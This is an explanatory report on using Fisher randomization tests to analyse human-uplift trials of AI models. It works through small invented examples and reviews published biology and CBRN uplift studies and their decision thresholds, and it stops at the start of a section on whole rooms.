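# Fisher randomization tests for human-uplift trials of AI models

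## What a human-uplift trial is and how a randomization test works

A human-uplift trial is an experiment that measures uplift, which is how much access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task compared with a stated alternative. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, or arms, and give everyone the same task. People in the AI arm may use the model, while those in the comparison arm work without it, usually with an ordinary internet connection. Some trials instead give both arms a model and vary its safeguards.

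In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), the British statistician Ronald Fisher described his randomization test, a method for analysing experiments of this kind. The test calculates how often the random division into arms would, by itself, have produced a gap at least as large as the observed one if access to the model had changed nobody's result. The analyst gets the answer by counting, without assuming that the results follow a bell curve or that the sample is large. Both assumptions are often false in uplift trials.

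### Who runs these trials, and what for

Most safety testing of AI models scores them on fixed sets of questions, with no human user involved. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. A model's quiz score can't answer that question, so researchers ran a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory.

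The internet is a deliberate choice of comparison. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that an AI model's usefulness for biological misuse should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. A model that only repeats information a search engine would have found gives no uplift in this sense, however alarming that information is.

AI developers ran some of the first trials. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* randomly assigned people to use the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, and found mild gains in the accuracy and completeness of answers from those with GPT-4. Anthropic gave two groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator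 Human uplift trials* (2025), a table covering seven developers, lists no other human-uplift trial, but it omits OpenAI's GPT-4 study.

Outside the companies, uplift studies cover more than biology. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in the summer of 2025. Most worked at universities or independent research institutes. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, all but one of them randomized trials. Six concerned biology, and the rest covered software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine, social science and other subjects. Seven of the 16 examined in some way whether AI could help an attacker do serious harm.

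The results of uplift trials inform decisions about releasing models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that notable uplift in Anthropic's bioweapons-acquisition trials contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of its safety policy. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, lists two uplift trials among the evaluations, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. Laws also add to the demand for evidence. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations. These laws cover evaluations in general, but uplift trials are relevant to them because so few other methods measure what a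 model does for its users.

These documents differ in what they mean by "uplift". According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute associates it with harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word suggests a gain, but some trials find none, so in this report uplift can be zero or negative.

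### Few people, lopsided scores

Uplift trials are expensive, and many are small. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier trials for having only eight to ten participants.

The tasks are also hard, because a trial about dangerous or expert work has to use tasks that most novices cannot do. Scores therefore cluster near zero. In the 153-novice trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), about one participant in seventeen completed the core laboratory tasks. A score cannot fall below zero but can rise far above the typical value, so a few strong performers make the distribution skewed, meaning that it stretches out toward high scores.

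Access to AI tends to widen the spread of results further, because people differ so much in what they get out of a model. One interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues to expect little uplift in a complete novice who has never used generative AI, but perhaps success from the same person after six months of learning the tools. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices working with those models, which suggests that many participants were not getting the best help the models could give. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts of the 153-novice trial and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. An AI arm may therefore contain some people whom the model barely helped, some whom it misled, and a few who did extremely well.

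For a pass-or-fail outcome, the extra spread comes from the change in the success rate. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is *p*(1 − *p*), which grows as *p* rises towards one half. Zhang and colleagues put novice accuracy at about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, the variance roughly triples, from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048 to 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.141. On an easy task where a model lifted nearly everyone to full marks, the AI arm would instead have the smaller variance.

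Textbook methods for comparing two averages assume that the data are roughly normally distributed or that the samples are large enough for departures from normality to matter little. Some also assume equal spread in the two arms. These assumptions are doubtful in a small trial where one or two participants in the AI arm score far above the rest.

### Two kinds of "no effect"

An invented trial of eight people is small enough to work through by hand. Each person has a fixed time to produce as many correct items as possible. A random draw puts four people in the AI arm and four in the comparison arm. The comparison arm scores 2, 3, 4 and 5, an average of 3.5. The AI arm scores 1, 6, 9 and 30, an average of 11.5. The difference is 8 in favour of AI access, and most of it comes from the person who scored 30.

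Statisticians define "access had no effect" precisely using potential outcomes, a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923. Each participant *i* has two potential outcomes: *Y*ᵢ(1), the score they would get with the model, and *Y*ᵢ(0), the score they would get without it. The effect of access on that person is the difference *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because each person takes part in only one arm. Using only two scores per person assumes that everyone in the AI arm gets the same model and that one participant's result does not depend on who else has access.

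Fisher's hypothesis is that access changed nobody's result:

*Y*ᵢ(1) = *Y*ᵢ(0) for every participant *i*.

This is the sharp null. Ding (2014), in *A Paradox From Randomization-Based Causal Inference*, traces the name to a 1980 paper by Donald Rubin. "Sharp" refers to the fact that the hypothesis pins down every unseen score. If access makes no difference to anyone, then the person who scored 30 with the model would have scored 30 without it, and the analyst can complete the whole table:

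| Person | Arm | Score without AI | Score with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | comparison | 2 | (2) |
| B | comparison | 3 | (3) |
| C | comparison | 4 | (4) |
| D | comparison | 5 | (5) |
| E | AI | (1) | 1 |
| F | AI | (6) | 6 |
| G | AI | (9) | 9 |
| H | AI | (30) | 30 |

The scores in brackets come from the sharp null. They are assumed for the test and may well be false.

Neyman was interested in a different hypothesis, the weak null, under which the individual effects average out to zero:

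(1/*n*) × Σ [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)] = 0.

Suppose access to the model raised the scores of four of the eight people by three items each and lowered the scores of the other four by three items each. The weak null would then be true and the sharp null false. Whenever the sharp null is true, the weak null is also true, but the weak null doesn't determine each person's missing score. Person H could have scored 30, 12 or 0 without the model, as long as the effects across all eight people averaged to zero. The randomization test needs the completed table, so its guarantee applies to the sharp null. Using it to test the weak null can give a misleading answer when the arms differ in spread.

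### The test, step by step

The analyst first picks a test statistic, a single number that summarizes how far apart the arms are. Here it is the mean of the AI arm minus the mean of the comparison arm. The procedure is then:

1. Fill in the unseen scores under the sharp null, as in the table above.
2. Redraw the assignment: put people into arms in another way that the trial's own random draw could have produced.
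3. Recompute the statistic for that assignment, using the completed table.
4. Repeat for every possible assignment, and count how many give a value at least as large as the one the trial actually gave.

All the recomputed values together form the reference distribution. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the observed value. A small p-value means that random assignment would rarely produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if access had changed nothing.

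There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, and the draw made each equally likely. The eight scores sum to 60, so if the four in the AI arm sum to *S*, the difference in means is *S*/4 − (60 − *S*)/4 = (*S* − 30)/2. The actual AI arm sums to 46, which gives a difference of 8. Another assignment gives a difference at least that large only if its AI arm sums to 46 or more.

Without the 30 the best possible sum is 9 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 24, so the AI arm must contain the 30. It must contain the 9 too, since 30 + 6 + 5 + 4 is only 45. That leaves two places, and their scores have to add up to at least 7. Nine pairs qualify:

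| Scores in the AI arm | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| 30, 9, 6, 1 (the actual trial) | 8 |
| 30, 9, 5, 2 | 8 |
| 30, 9, 4, 3 | 8 |
| 30, 9, 6, 2 | 8.5 |
| 30, 9, 5, 3 | 8.5 |
| 30, 9, 6, 3 | 9 |
| 30, 9, 5, 4 | 9 |
| 30, 9, 6, 4 | 9.5 |
| 30, 9, 6, 5 | 10 |

The p-value is 9/70, or 0.129. If the model had no effect on any participant, random assignment would still give the AI arm an advantage of 8 items or more in about one of every eight trials. The p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is not strong evidence against the sharp null.

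This p-value is one-sided because it counts only differences of 8 or more in favour of the AI arm. If an analyst would have found it equally striking for the AI arm to do 8 items worse, they also count differences of −8 or lower. Swapping the arms in each of the nine assignments gives nine more, so the two-sided p-value is 18/70, or 0.257.

The number 70 also appears in Fisher's best-known example, which Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) retells. A woman claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, and presented them in random order. She picked out all four milk-first cups. If she had no ability to tell them apart, her choice would have been right for one of the 70 possible orders, so the p-value was 1/70, or 0.014.

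### Why the answer is exact

Suppose the sharp null is true and someone knows all eight scores before the draw. That person could list the 70 assignments from the largest difference to the smallest, with the p-value beside each. The random draw then picks one line of the list, each with probability 1/70. The first line has a difference of 10 and a p-value of 1/70, and the second has a difference of 9.5 and a p-value of 2/70. The next two tie at a difference of 9, so both have a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057, which is just above 0.05. Only the first two lines have a p-value of 0.05 or less, so a test with that threshold rejects a true sharp null 2/70 of the time, or 2.9%.

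The same reasoning works for any scores and any threshold *u* between 0 and 1. When the sharp null is true,

Pr(p-value ≤ *u*) ≤ *u*.

The false-positive rate, meaning how often the test rejects a true hypothesis, never exceeds the threshold the analyst chose. The rate can be lower than the threshold, as it is here, because a short list with ties allows only a few distinct p-values.

This argument holds whatever the shape of the data. The reference distribution for the eight people looks nothing like a bell curve. Whichever arm gets person H is ahead by at least 3 items, even if its other members are the three weakest people in the trial, so none of the 70 differences falls between −3 and 3. A normal curve centred on zero would peak in the middle of that gap.

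The test also remains valid when the arms have unequal spread, as long as the hypothesis is the sharp null. The standard deviation is about 12.8 in the AI arm and about 1.3 in the comparison arm. But if access changed nobody's score, the eight scores would be the same under any assignment, so the difference in spread would come entirely from which arm the participant who scored 30 was assigned to. The test counts every possible assignment, including those that put this participant in the other arm, so it needs no large-sample approximation, which could be inaccurate at *n* = 8.

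The argument does depend on the random draw, so the 70 assignments must be the ones the trial could have produced, with the probabilities it gave them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one cohort of ten people alternated between working with and without AI from one task to the next, on a fixed schedule. This schedule leaves no random draw for the analyst to repeat, though it can be a sensible way to balance a comparison.

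### What 0.129 leaves open

A p-value of 0.129 means that if the model had no effect, there would be a 12.9% chance of a gap at least this large. It is not the probability that the model had no effect. Calculating that probability would require further assumptions about how plausible an effect was before the trial.

The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If person H's score were 300 instead of 30, the difference in means would rise from 8 to 75.5, but the p-value would stay at 9/70, because the same nine assignments would still be the only ones that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. A statistic that uses the spread of the scores, or their ranks, would behave differently, but its p-value would still describe how surprising the gap is, and estimating the gap's size would still require other methods.

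The sharp null is false if access to the model changed even one person's score, so rejecting it would have supported only the claim that the model affected at least one of these eight people. It would not have identified who benefited, and the gain might have been person H's alone. The result also applies only to these eight, because the random draw assigned them to arms but did not select them from the wider population. Whether other people, or these people with next year's model, would show the same effect depends on how the researchers recruited participants and what they tested.

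A large p-value in a tiny trial is weak evidence of safety. Eight people can be assigned to two equal arms in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, if only one assignment gives the most extreme result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 for claiming a new causal effect, which no result from this design could meet. Ten people can be assigned to two equal arms in 252 ways, so a trial of that size could meet the threshold, but only with the most extreme outcome, which gives a p-value of 1/252, or 0.004.

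*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot at Los Alamos, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because the context varies too much, and recommends rich description of how people use the model instead. The objection is fair when a study treats a single yes-or-no verdict as its finding, but it has less force against the randomization test, which makes no claim about other contexts. A developer who cites a gap between two small arms when deciding on safeguards needs to know whether the gap reflects more than chance in the random assignment, and description cannot show that.

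### Trials too large to count

Listing every assignment soon becomes impossible. A trial with 110 participants, the median in the sample that Paskov and colleagues discussed, has about 10³² equal splits. The analyst therefore has a computer draw a random selection of *B* assignments by the trial's own procedure, recomputes the statistic for each, and counts the number *b* that are at least as large as the observed value. The Monte Carlo p-value, so called because it rests on random draws, is

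p = (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

The added ones count the observed assignment, which is itself a possible draw and matches its own value. Without them, the estimated p-value can be zero, which would imply that the result was impossible under the sharp null. Suppose the observed assignment is the single most extreme of the 70, so the true p-value is 1/70, and the analyst takes 99 random draws. About one time in four, none of the draws will hit that assignment, and *b*/*B* will be zero. With the ones included, the p-value is always at least 1/(*B* + 1).

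They also preserve the guarantee. When the sharp null is true, the actual assignment and the *B* redrawn assignments all come from the same random procedure, so the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 values, apart from ties. The chance that it ranks in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%. *A First Course in Causal Inference*, which credits the correction to a 2010 paper by Phipson and Smyth, notes that this holds for any number of draws.

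More draws make the p-value vary less from run to run. With *B* draws, the standard deviation of the plain fraction across runs is at most 1/(2√*B*), which is half a percentage point for 10,000 draws. For the eight-person trial, 9,999 draws would give about 1,286 differences of 8 or more and a p-value close to 0.129, and most repeat runs would give a p-value between 0.122 and 0.135. A run of that size takes seconds on a laptop, so an analyst whose p-value falls near a threshold can take more draws.

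## Turning the safety question into a null hypothesis

In the eight-person trial, the sharp null matched the question, which was whether access to the model changed anyone's result. People deciding whether to release a model also ask other questions, and each one needs its own hypothesis.

| Question | Conditions compared | Hypothesis to test | What rejecting it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model help at all? | Model, internet only | Everyone scores the same under both | The model changed someone's result |
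| Does model A help more than model B? | Model A, model B | Everyone scores the same with either | The choice of model changed someone's result |
| Does a safeguard remove the help? | Model with the safeguard, model without it | Everyone scores the same with either | The safeguard changed someone's result |
| Is uplift below a danger threshold? | Model, internet only | Average uplift is at or above the threshold | Uplift is below the threshold |

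For the first three questions, "no difference for anyone" is the natural starting hypothesis. Under it, each person's unseen score equals their observed score, so the randomization test applies directly.

The third question needs care because a safeguard can reduce the help without removing it. If the safeguard removed the help completely, people with the guarded model would do no better than people with the internet alone. A test cannot establish this by failing to find a difference, so the analyst has to treat it as a threshold question and ask whether the remaining uplift is below some small amount.

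A developer who wants to claim that uplift is below a dangerous level starts with the null hypothesis that it is at or above that level, then looks for data that would be unlikely if that were true. A test limits how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, so this choice limits the risk of declaring a dangerous model safe. A null hypothesis of "no difference" would instead limit the risk of a false alarm.

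A threshold hypothesis usually isn't sharp. Suppose the danger threshold in the eight-person trial were 10 items. An analyst could fill in the table by assuming that access adds exactly 10 items to everyone's score, but then person E, who scored 1 with the model, would have scored −9 without it. The realistic hypothesis is about the average effect, which doesn't determine individual scores. Testing it requires the methods for average and bounded effects described later.

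### Why "no significant uplift" does not mean "safe"

Suppose a model raises each novice's chance of completing a task from 20% to 60%, and researchers run a trial with five people in each arm. At a threshold of 0.05, the one-sided randomization test rejects "no difference" only if the successes split 5–0, 5–1 or 4–0 in favour of the AI arm. The trial would therefore detect this tripling of the success rate only about 14% of the time.

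The task can also be too easy to show uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial of eight people that found no evidence of uplift. The protocols were fairly basic and everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, so the model had little room to help. Anthropic concluded that the trial gave no strong evidence either way.

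For its 2025 bioweapons-planning trial, Anthropic judged that risk would stay acceptable if people with the model scored up to 2.8 times as high as people without it, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. People without a model averaged 25%, those with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (a ratio of 1.70), and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (a ratio of 2.53). Both ratios are below 2.8, but Anthropic considered Opus 4's too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

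That caution was reasonable given the size of the trial. Anthropic reported spreads of 13, 11 and 13 percentage points around the three averages. If these are standard deviations and each arm had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval (a range that captures the true value in about 95% of trials) runs from 1.7 to 3.8 for Opus 4 and from 1.1 to 2.6 for Sonnet 4. Only the Sonnet 4 interval is entirely below the 2.8 threshold. If they are standard errors, the intervals are much wider and neither model is clearly below the threshold.

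No result in this trial could have reached the upper threshold of 5, because the comparison arm averaged 25% and even perfect scores in the AI arm would have given a ratio of 4.

### Comparing three arms

A trial with three arms can answer several of these questions at once. Suppose researchers randomly assign nine people, three to each arm, and get these scores:

| Arm | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
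| Internet only | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| Model with safeguards | 1, 5, 6 | 4 |
| Model without safeguards | 7, 8, 9 | 8 |

To test whether the safeguards make a difference, the analyst assumes that everyone would score the same with either version of the model. For the six people who had a model, this assumption gives the score they would have had with the other version. It doesn't determine what the three internet-only people would have scored with a model, so the analyst keeps those three in their group and redraws the assignments of only the other six.

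This matches the trial's own random assignment because, once the internet arm was filled, all 20 ways of splitting the remaining six people were equally likely. Only one of those splits puts 7, 8 and 9 together in the arm without safeguards, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Comparing the unguarded model with the internet also gives 0.05, while comparing the guarded model with the internet gives 7/20, or 0.35.

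Redrawing all nine people for a pairwise test would be a mistake. In the comparison of the guarded model with the internet, it would mix in the scores 7, 8 and 9, which may be high only because those people had the unguarded model. The hypothesis does not determine what they would have scored without it.

If each of the three tests has a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive can approach 15%. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/3, or about 0.017. But with only 20 splits per comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, so no comparison in this trial could meet the corrected threshold.

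A maximum statistic makes better use of the data. The analyst computes all three differences, each signed so that a positive value would indicate uplift or a working safeguard, and keeps only the largest, which here is 8 − 3 = 5. The null hypothesis is now that each person would get the same score under all three conditions, so the analyst can reassign all nine people to conditions in 1,680 ways.

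For a difference in means of 5 or more, one arm's total must exceed another's by at least 15. The scores 1 to 9 can form 18 pairs of groups that differ by this much, and each pair can be assigned to the arms in three ways that match the expected direction. That gives 54 of the 1,680 possible assignments, for a p-value of 0.032. The three comparisons lead to only one decision, so the test's overall false-positive rate stays at or below 5%.

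Rejecting this joint hypothesis shows only that the conditions differ somewhere. With exactly three arms, the analyst can then run each pairwise test at the full 0.05 threshold. This is safe because if any two of the pairwise hypotheses are true, the third must be true as well:

- If all three are true, a false positive requires the joint test to reject first, which happens at most 5% of the time.
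- If only one is true, only one test can produce a false positive, and it does so at most 5% of the time.

In the example, the analyst can conclude that the unguarded model changed results compared with both the internet and the guarded model. The 0.35 for the guarded model does not show that the safeguards removed all the help.

This shortcut fails with four or more arms. Conditions A and B might be identical, and C and D might be identical, while the two pairs differ from each other. The joint test would then rightly reject, and the two true hypotheses would be tested separately, giving two chances of a false positive. Analysts can also test such combinations jointly, or use a Bonferroni correction. If the arms differ in size, analysts should also divide each difference by its standard error before taking the maximum, because otherwise comparisons involving the smallest arms tend to determine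 the maximum.

### What developers have run

Anthropic ran an early trial with three arms. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists it in a table of earlier work (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). According to the table, the trial involved 30 experts and two versions of Claude 3, one trained to be harmless and one without that training, and found no significant uplift. The entry gives no statistical method, and the paper says elsewhere that Anthropic's assessments from that year had no control groups, so the entry is weak evidence about what the trial found.

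Anthropic's later trials have mostly compared models with each other. The 2025 planning trial compared Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and the internet. In 2026, Anthropic had biologists with PhD-level training write a demanding virology protocol. Six had the internet only, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Claude Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of 18, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. If Anthropic assigned people at random, a randomization test comparing the two models would reshuffle the model assignments among those 22 people and keep the six internet-only assignments fixed. But Anthropic does not describe the assignment as random, and it labels only the Mythos Preview arm as free of safeguards, so the comparison may mix a change of model with a change of safeguards.

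An earlier trial with the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6. But participants in the earlier trial had four days to finish instead of three, and people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. The difference is therefore weak evidence about which model helps more.

Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the Mythos Preview arm had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. This threshold measures the quality of the protocols, not uplift, so experts who could write excellent protocols without AI would meet it even if the model added nothing.

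For its next model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant uplift over an internet-only control group in a chemical exercise. Its biology trial had five three-person teams, and Anthropic described no comparison arm. The teams reported moderate to high uplift, but a randomization test can't assess that uplift without a comparison arm, because there is no assignment to redraw.

A study from outside this field gives a clear example of random assignment to different versions of a model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the same language model, which ranged in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks.

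The study measured attachment and wellbeing, not task performance or safeguards against misuse, but it shows how a trial can support a claim of little difference. Participants rated the warmer versions 0.22 points more helpful than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.85 to 2.29. The trial was large enough to make an average difference of, say, 5 points implausible, which a large p-value alone would not have done.

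### A proposed rule for exceeding a threshold

Most of these trials lacked a decision rule that combined a statistical test with a minimum effect size. In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights proposed one and applied it to an unreleased model. In their study, 527 participants with limited scientific training wrote attack plans, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

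The study divided participants into three groups. One planned with the internet only, and another planned with the model from the start. The third planned with the internet on the first day, then revised the plan with the model on the second. Gupta and colleagues call the model's help with new plans "generative uplift" and its help with existing plans "revisionist uplift". They count uplift as material if at least one measure of plan quality meets two conditions for both kinds:

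1. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, using tests based on ranks and a Bonferroni correction.
2. The observed gain is at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Only the radiological plans met the standard, even though experts had rated 19% to 69% of the model-assisted work in each of the four domains as expert-level. The quality of the assisted work therefore did not reliably indicate uplift. Amazon then added mitigations and retested, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

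The second condition is useful because a large trial can make a trivial gain statistically significant. But the rule is better suited to raising an alarm than to ruling out danger. Its tests take "no difference" as the null hypothesis, and it compares the observed gain with the 10% line without allowing for uncertainty. If the true gain were exactly 10%, the observed gain would fall below that line about half the time, however large the trial. The Bonferroni correction and the requirement that both kinds of uplift pass make an alarm even less likely. To show that uplift is below 10%, a developer would need a confidence interval entirely below 10%.

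The revisionist comparison is also weak because it compares the same people's plans before and after they used the model, and they had up to four more hours to work on them. Some of any improvement could come from the extra time. Randomly assigning a second group to revise its plans with only the internet would separate the two effects and give the analyst an assignment to redraw in the randomization test.

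### Whether uplift trials should test hypotheses at all

The strongest case against testing comes from the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Researchers randomly split ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five and asked them to get bacteria to produce a protein, a three-day job. Three people in the AI arm and one in the comparison arm finished on the first attempt.

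Of the 252 ways to split ten people five and five, 66 put at least three of the four successful people in the AI arm, so the one-sided p-value is 66/252, or 0.262. After a second attempt, four people in the AI arm and three in the comparison arm had succeeded, which raises the p-value to 0.5. The smallest possible p-value, 1/252, requires all five people in the AI arm to succeed and all five in the comparison arm to fail. If four people in the AI arm succeeded and none in the comparison arm did, the p-value would be 0.024.

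The pilot's researchers prefer description because people and settings vary so much, and they observed things that a p-value would not have shown. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that took video and audio repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model used in the final study gave such long answers that people lost time reading them. Findings like these could help a developer decide where to intervene, for instance by having a model refuse to explain how to operate certain equipment.

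Slowness is another problem for large trials. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the results of an extensive laboratory trial as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by contrast, justifies its 0.005 threshold on the ground that false positives in a young field can set bad precedents. A two-sided test in the ten-person design could not meet that threshold, because its smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The guidelines also recommend treating p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, reporting the size of the effect with a 95% confidence interval, and deciding beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice.

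This standard requires large trials. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. By the usual formula, a trial needs roughly 170 to 300 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect at the 0.005 level. The median trial that Paskov and colleagues discuss had 110 people in total. A stricter threshold also makes real uplift easier to miss, so a developer shouldn't be able to cite a p-value of 0.02 as reassurance just because it is above 0.005.

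A trial can be designed for both description and testing. The pilot report recommends dividing the task into stages that everyone attempts, even people who failed the stage before. In the pilot, only people who passed the first day went on to the second. Of those, one of four in the comparison arm passed the second day, against three of five in the AI arm. Leaving out the people who failed the first day breaks the random assignment. If everyone attempts every stage, observers can see where people get stuck, and the analyst can run a randomization test on each stage, correcting for the number of stages.

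## Repeating the random assignment the trial actually used

The p-value of 9/70 for the eight-person trial assumes that the researchers randomly drew four of the eight people for the AI arm. If they had flipped a coin for each person, or sent one whole room to the AI arm, the same eight scores would give a different p-value, because the set of possible assignments would be different. *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) includes redrawing assignments by the trial's own rule in its definition of the test.

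Each of the five rules below could have produced the actual assignment. The p-values are one-sided, for the observed difference of 8.

| How researchers assign people | What the analyst redraws | Possible assignments | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip for each person | Every coin | 256 | 0.125 |
| Four people out of eight | Which four | 70 | 0.129 |
| Two people from each of two strata | Which two in each stratum | 36 | 0.083 |
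| One person from each of four pairs | Which one in each pair | 16 | 0.125 |
| One room out of two | Which room | 2 | 0.5 |

### Coin flips and fixed arm sizes

Eight coin flips can land in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and only 70 of those put four people in each arm. Two of the 256 leave an arm empty, so the difference in means is undefined. If the analyst counts it as zero in those two cases, 32 of the 256 assignments give a difference of 8 or more, which gives the p-value of 0.125. For pass-or-fail results, Sudijono and colleagues avoid the undefined difference by dividing each arm's total by its expected size, here four, instead of its actual size.

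The analyst can also redraw only the 70 equal splits, which is called conditioning on the arm sizes. All 256 assignments were equally likely, so once the coins have produced an equal split, each of the 70 has probability 1/70 and the p-value is again 9/70. The guarantee still holds because it holds separately for every pair of arm sizes. If a test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time among 4–4 splits, among 5–3 splits and so on, it wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time overall.

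By the same argument, an analyst may narrow the redraws to any group of assignments that contains the real one, as long as the grouping depends only on facts fixed before the results came in. The argument does not justify adding assignments that the trial could not have produced.

Conditioning on the arm sizes weakens the test when coin flips produce unequal arms. If seven of eight people are assigned to one arm, only eight assignments remain, and the p-value can't go below 1/8. This split occurs in 16 of the 256 possible assignments, or about 6% of such trials. Small trials can avoid this risk by fixing the arm sizes in advance, which is called complete randomization.

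Shuffling all participants freely across arms is correct for complete randomization, and for fair coin flips if the analyst conditions on arm sizes. Most other designs need a more careful procedure.

### Strata and pairs

Suppose the researchers used a screening test to divide eight people into two strata, four low scorers and four high scorers. They then randomly assigned two people from each stratum to each arm. In the trial, the low scorers produced 1, 2, 3 and 6 correct items, and the high scorers produced 4, 5, 9 and 30. There are six ways to choose two people out of four, so the two strata allow 6 × 6 = 36 assignments.

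Six of the nine free shuffles that matched or exceeded the observed difference put three or four high screeners in the AI arm, which the stratified trial could not have done. The other three have AI arms of {30, 9, 6, 1}, {30, 9, 6, 2} and {30, 9, 6, 3}, so the p-value is 3/36, or 0.083.

A free shuffle would have given a p-value of 0.129, which is conservative but wastes information. In this trial, a free shuffle could never give a p-value below 0.05, whereas the correct test can give one as low as 1/36, or 0.028.

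The error is more serious when strata have different chances of getting the model. Suppose three of the four high screeners went to the AI arm but only one of the low screeners did. The AI arm would then tend to score higher even if the model did nothing. Of the 16 possible assignments, a free shuffle would give a p-value below 0.05 for two, those where the AI arm's scores are {30, 9, 6, 5} and {30, 9, 6, 4}. The test would therefore wrongly reject 12.5% of the time at a nominal 5% level. Redrawing within strata corrects the false-positive rate. The analyst can also keep the imbalance out of the statistic by computing the difference inside each stratum and averaging the results.

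An analyst can validly use the stratified p-value for a trial that used no strata if they committed to doing so before seeing the results. For example, if the researchers drew four people out of eight and happened to get two high screeners in each arm, the analyst could condition on that split and report 0.083. It is not valid to compute both p-values and report the smaller one.

Many uplift trials record only success or failure, and stratification is common enough to make exact methods for stratified pass-or-fail trials useful. The 153-novice laboratory trial, for example, was stratified. Li, Spertus and Stark (2025) developed two ways to compute an exact confidence interval for the average effect in such trials. As Sudijono and colleagues summarize them, the first method tests every set of unseen outcomes compatible with the data and keeps the average effects of the sets that the test does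 not reject. The second computes separate intervals from the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability of each number of successes in a random draw from a fixed group, and combines them with a Bonferroni correction.

Pairing is the extreme case of stratification, with two people in each stratum and one coin flip for each pair. Suppose the researchers had matched the eight people into four pairs whose scores, with the AI member first, were 1 and 2, 6 and 3, 9 and 4, and 30 and 5. The differences are −1, 3, 5 and 25, which total 32. The analyst swaps people only within pairs, and each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments. The total is at least 32 in two of them, the real assignment and the one that only changes −1 to +1, so the p-value is 2/16, or 0.125.

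Four pairs can never produce a one-sided p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625, so a trial using a 0.05 threshold needs at least five. With pass-or-fail results, a pair in which both people succeed or both fail doesn't affect the p-value, because swapping their assignments leaves the result unchanged. The paired test is then the exact version of McNemar's test. If six of ten pairs have exactly one success, and all six successes are in the AI arm, the one-sided p-value is 1/2⁶, or 0.016.

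### Whole rooms

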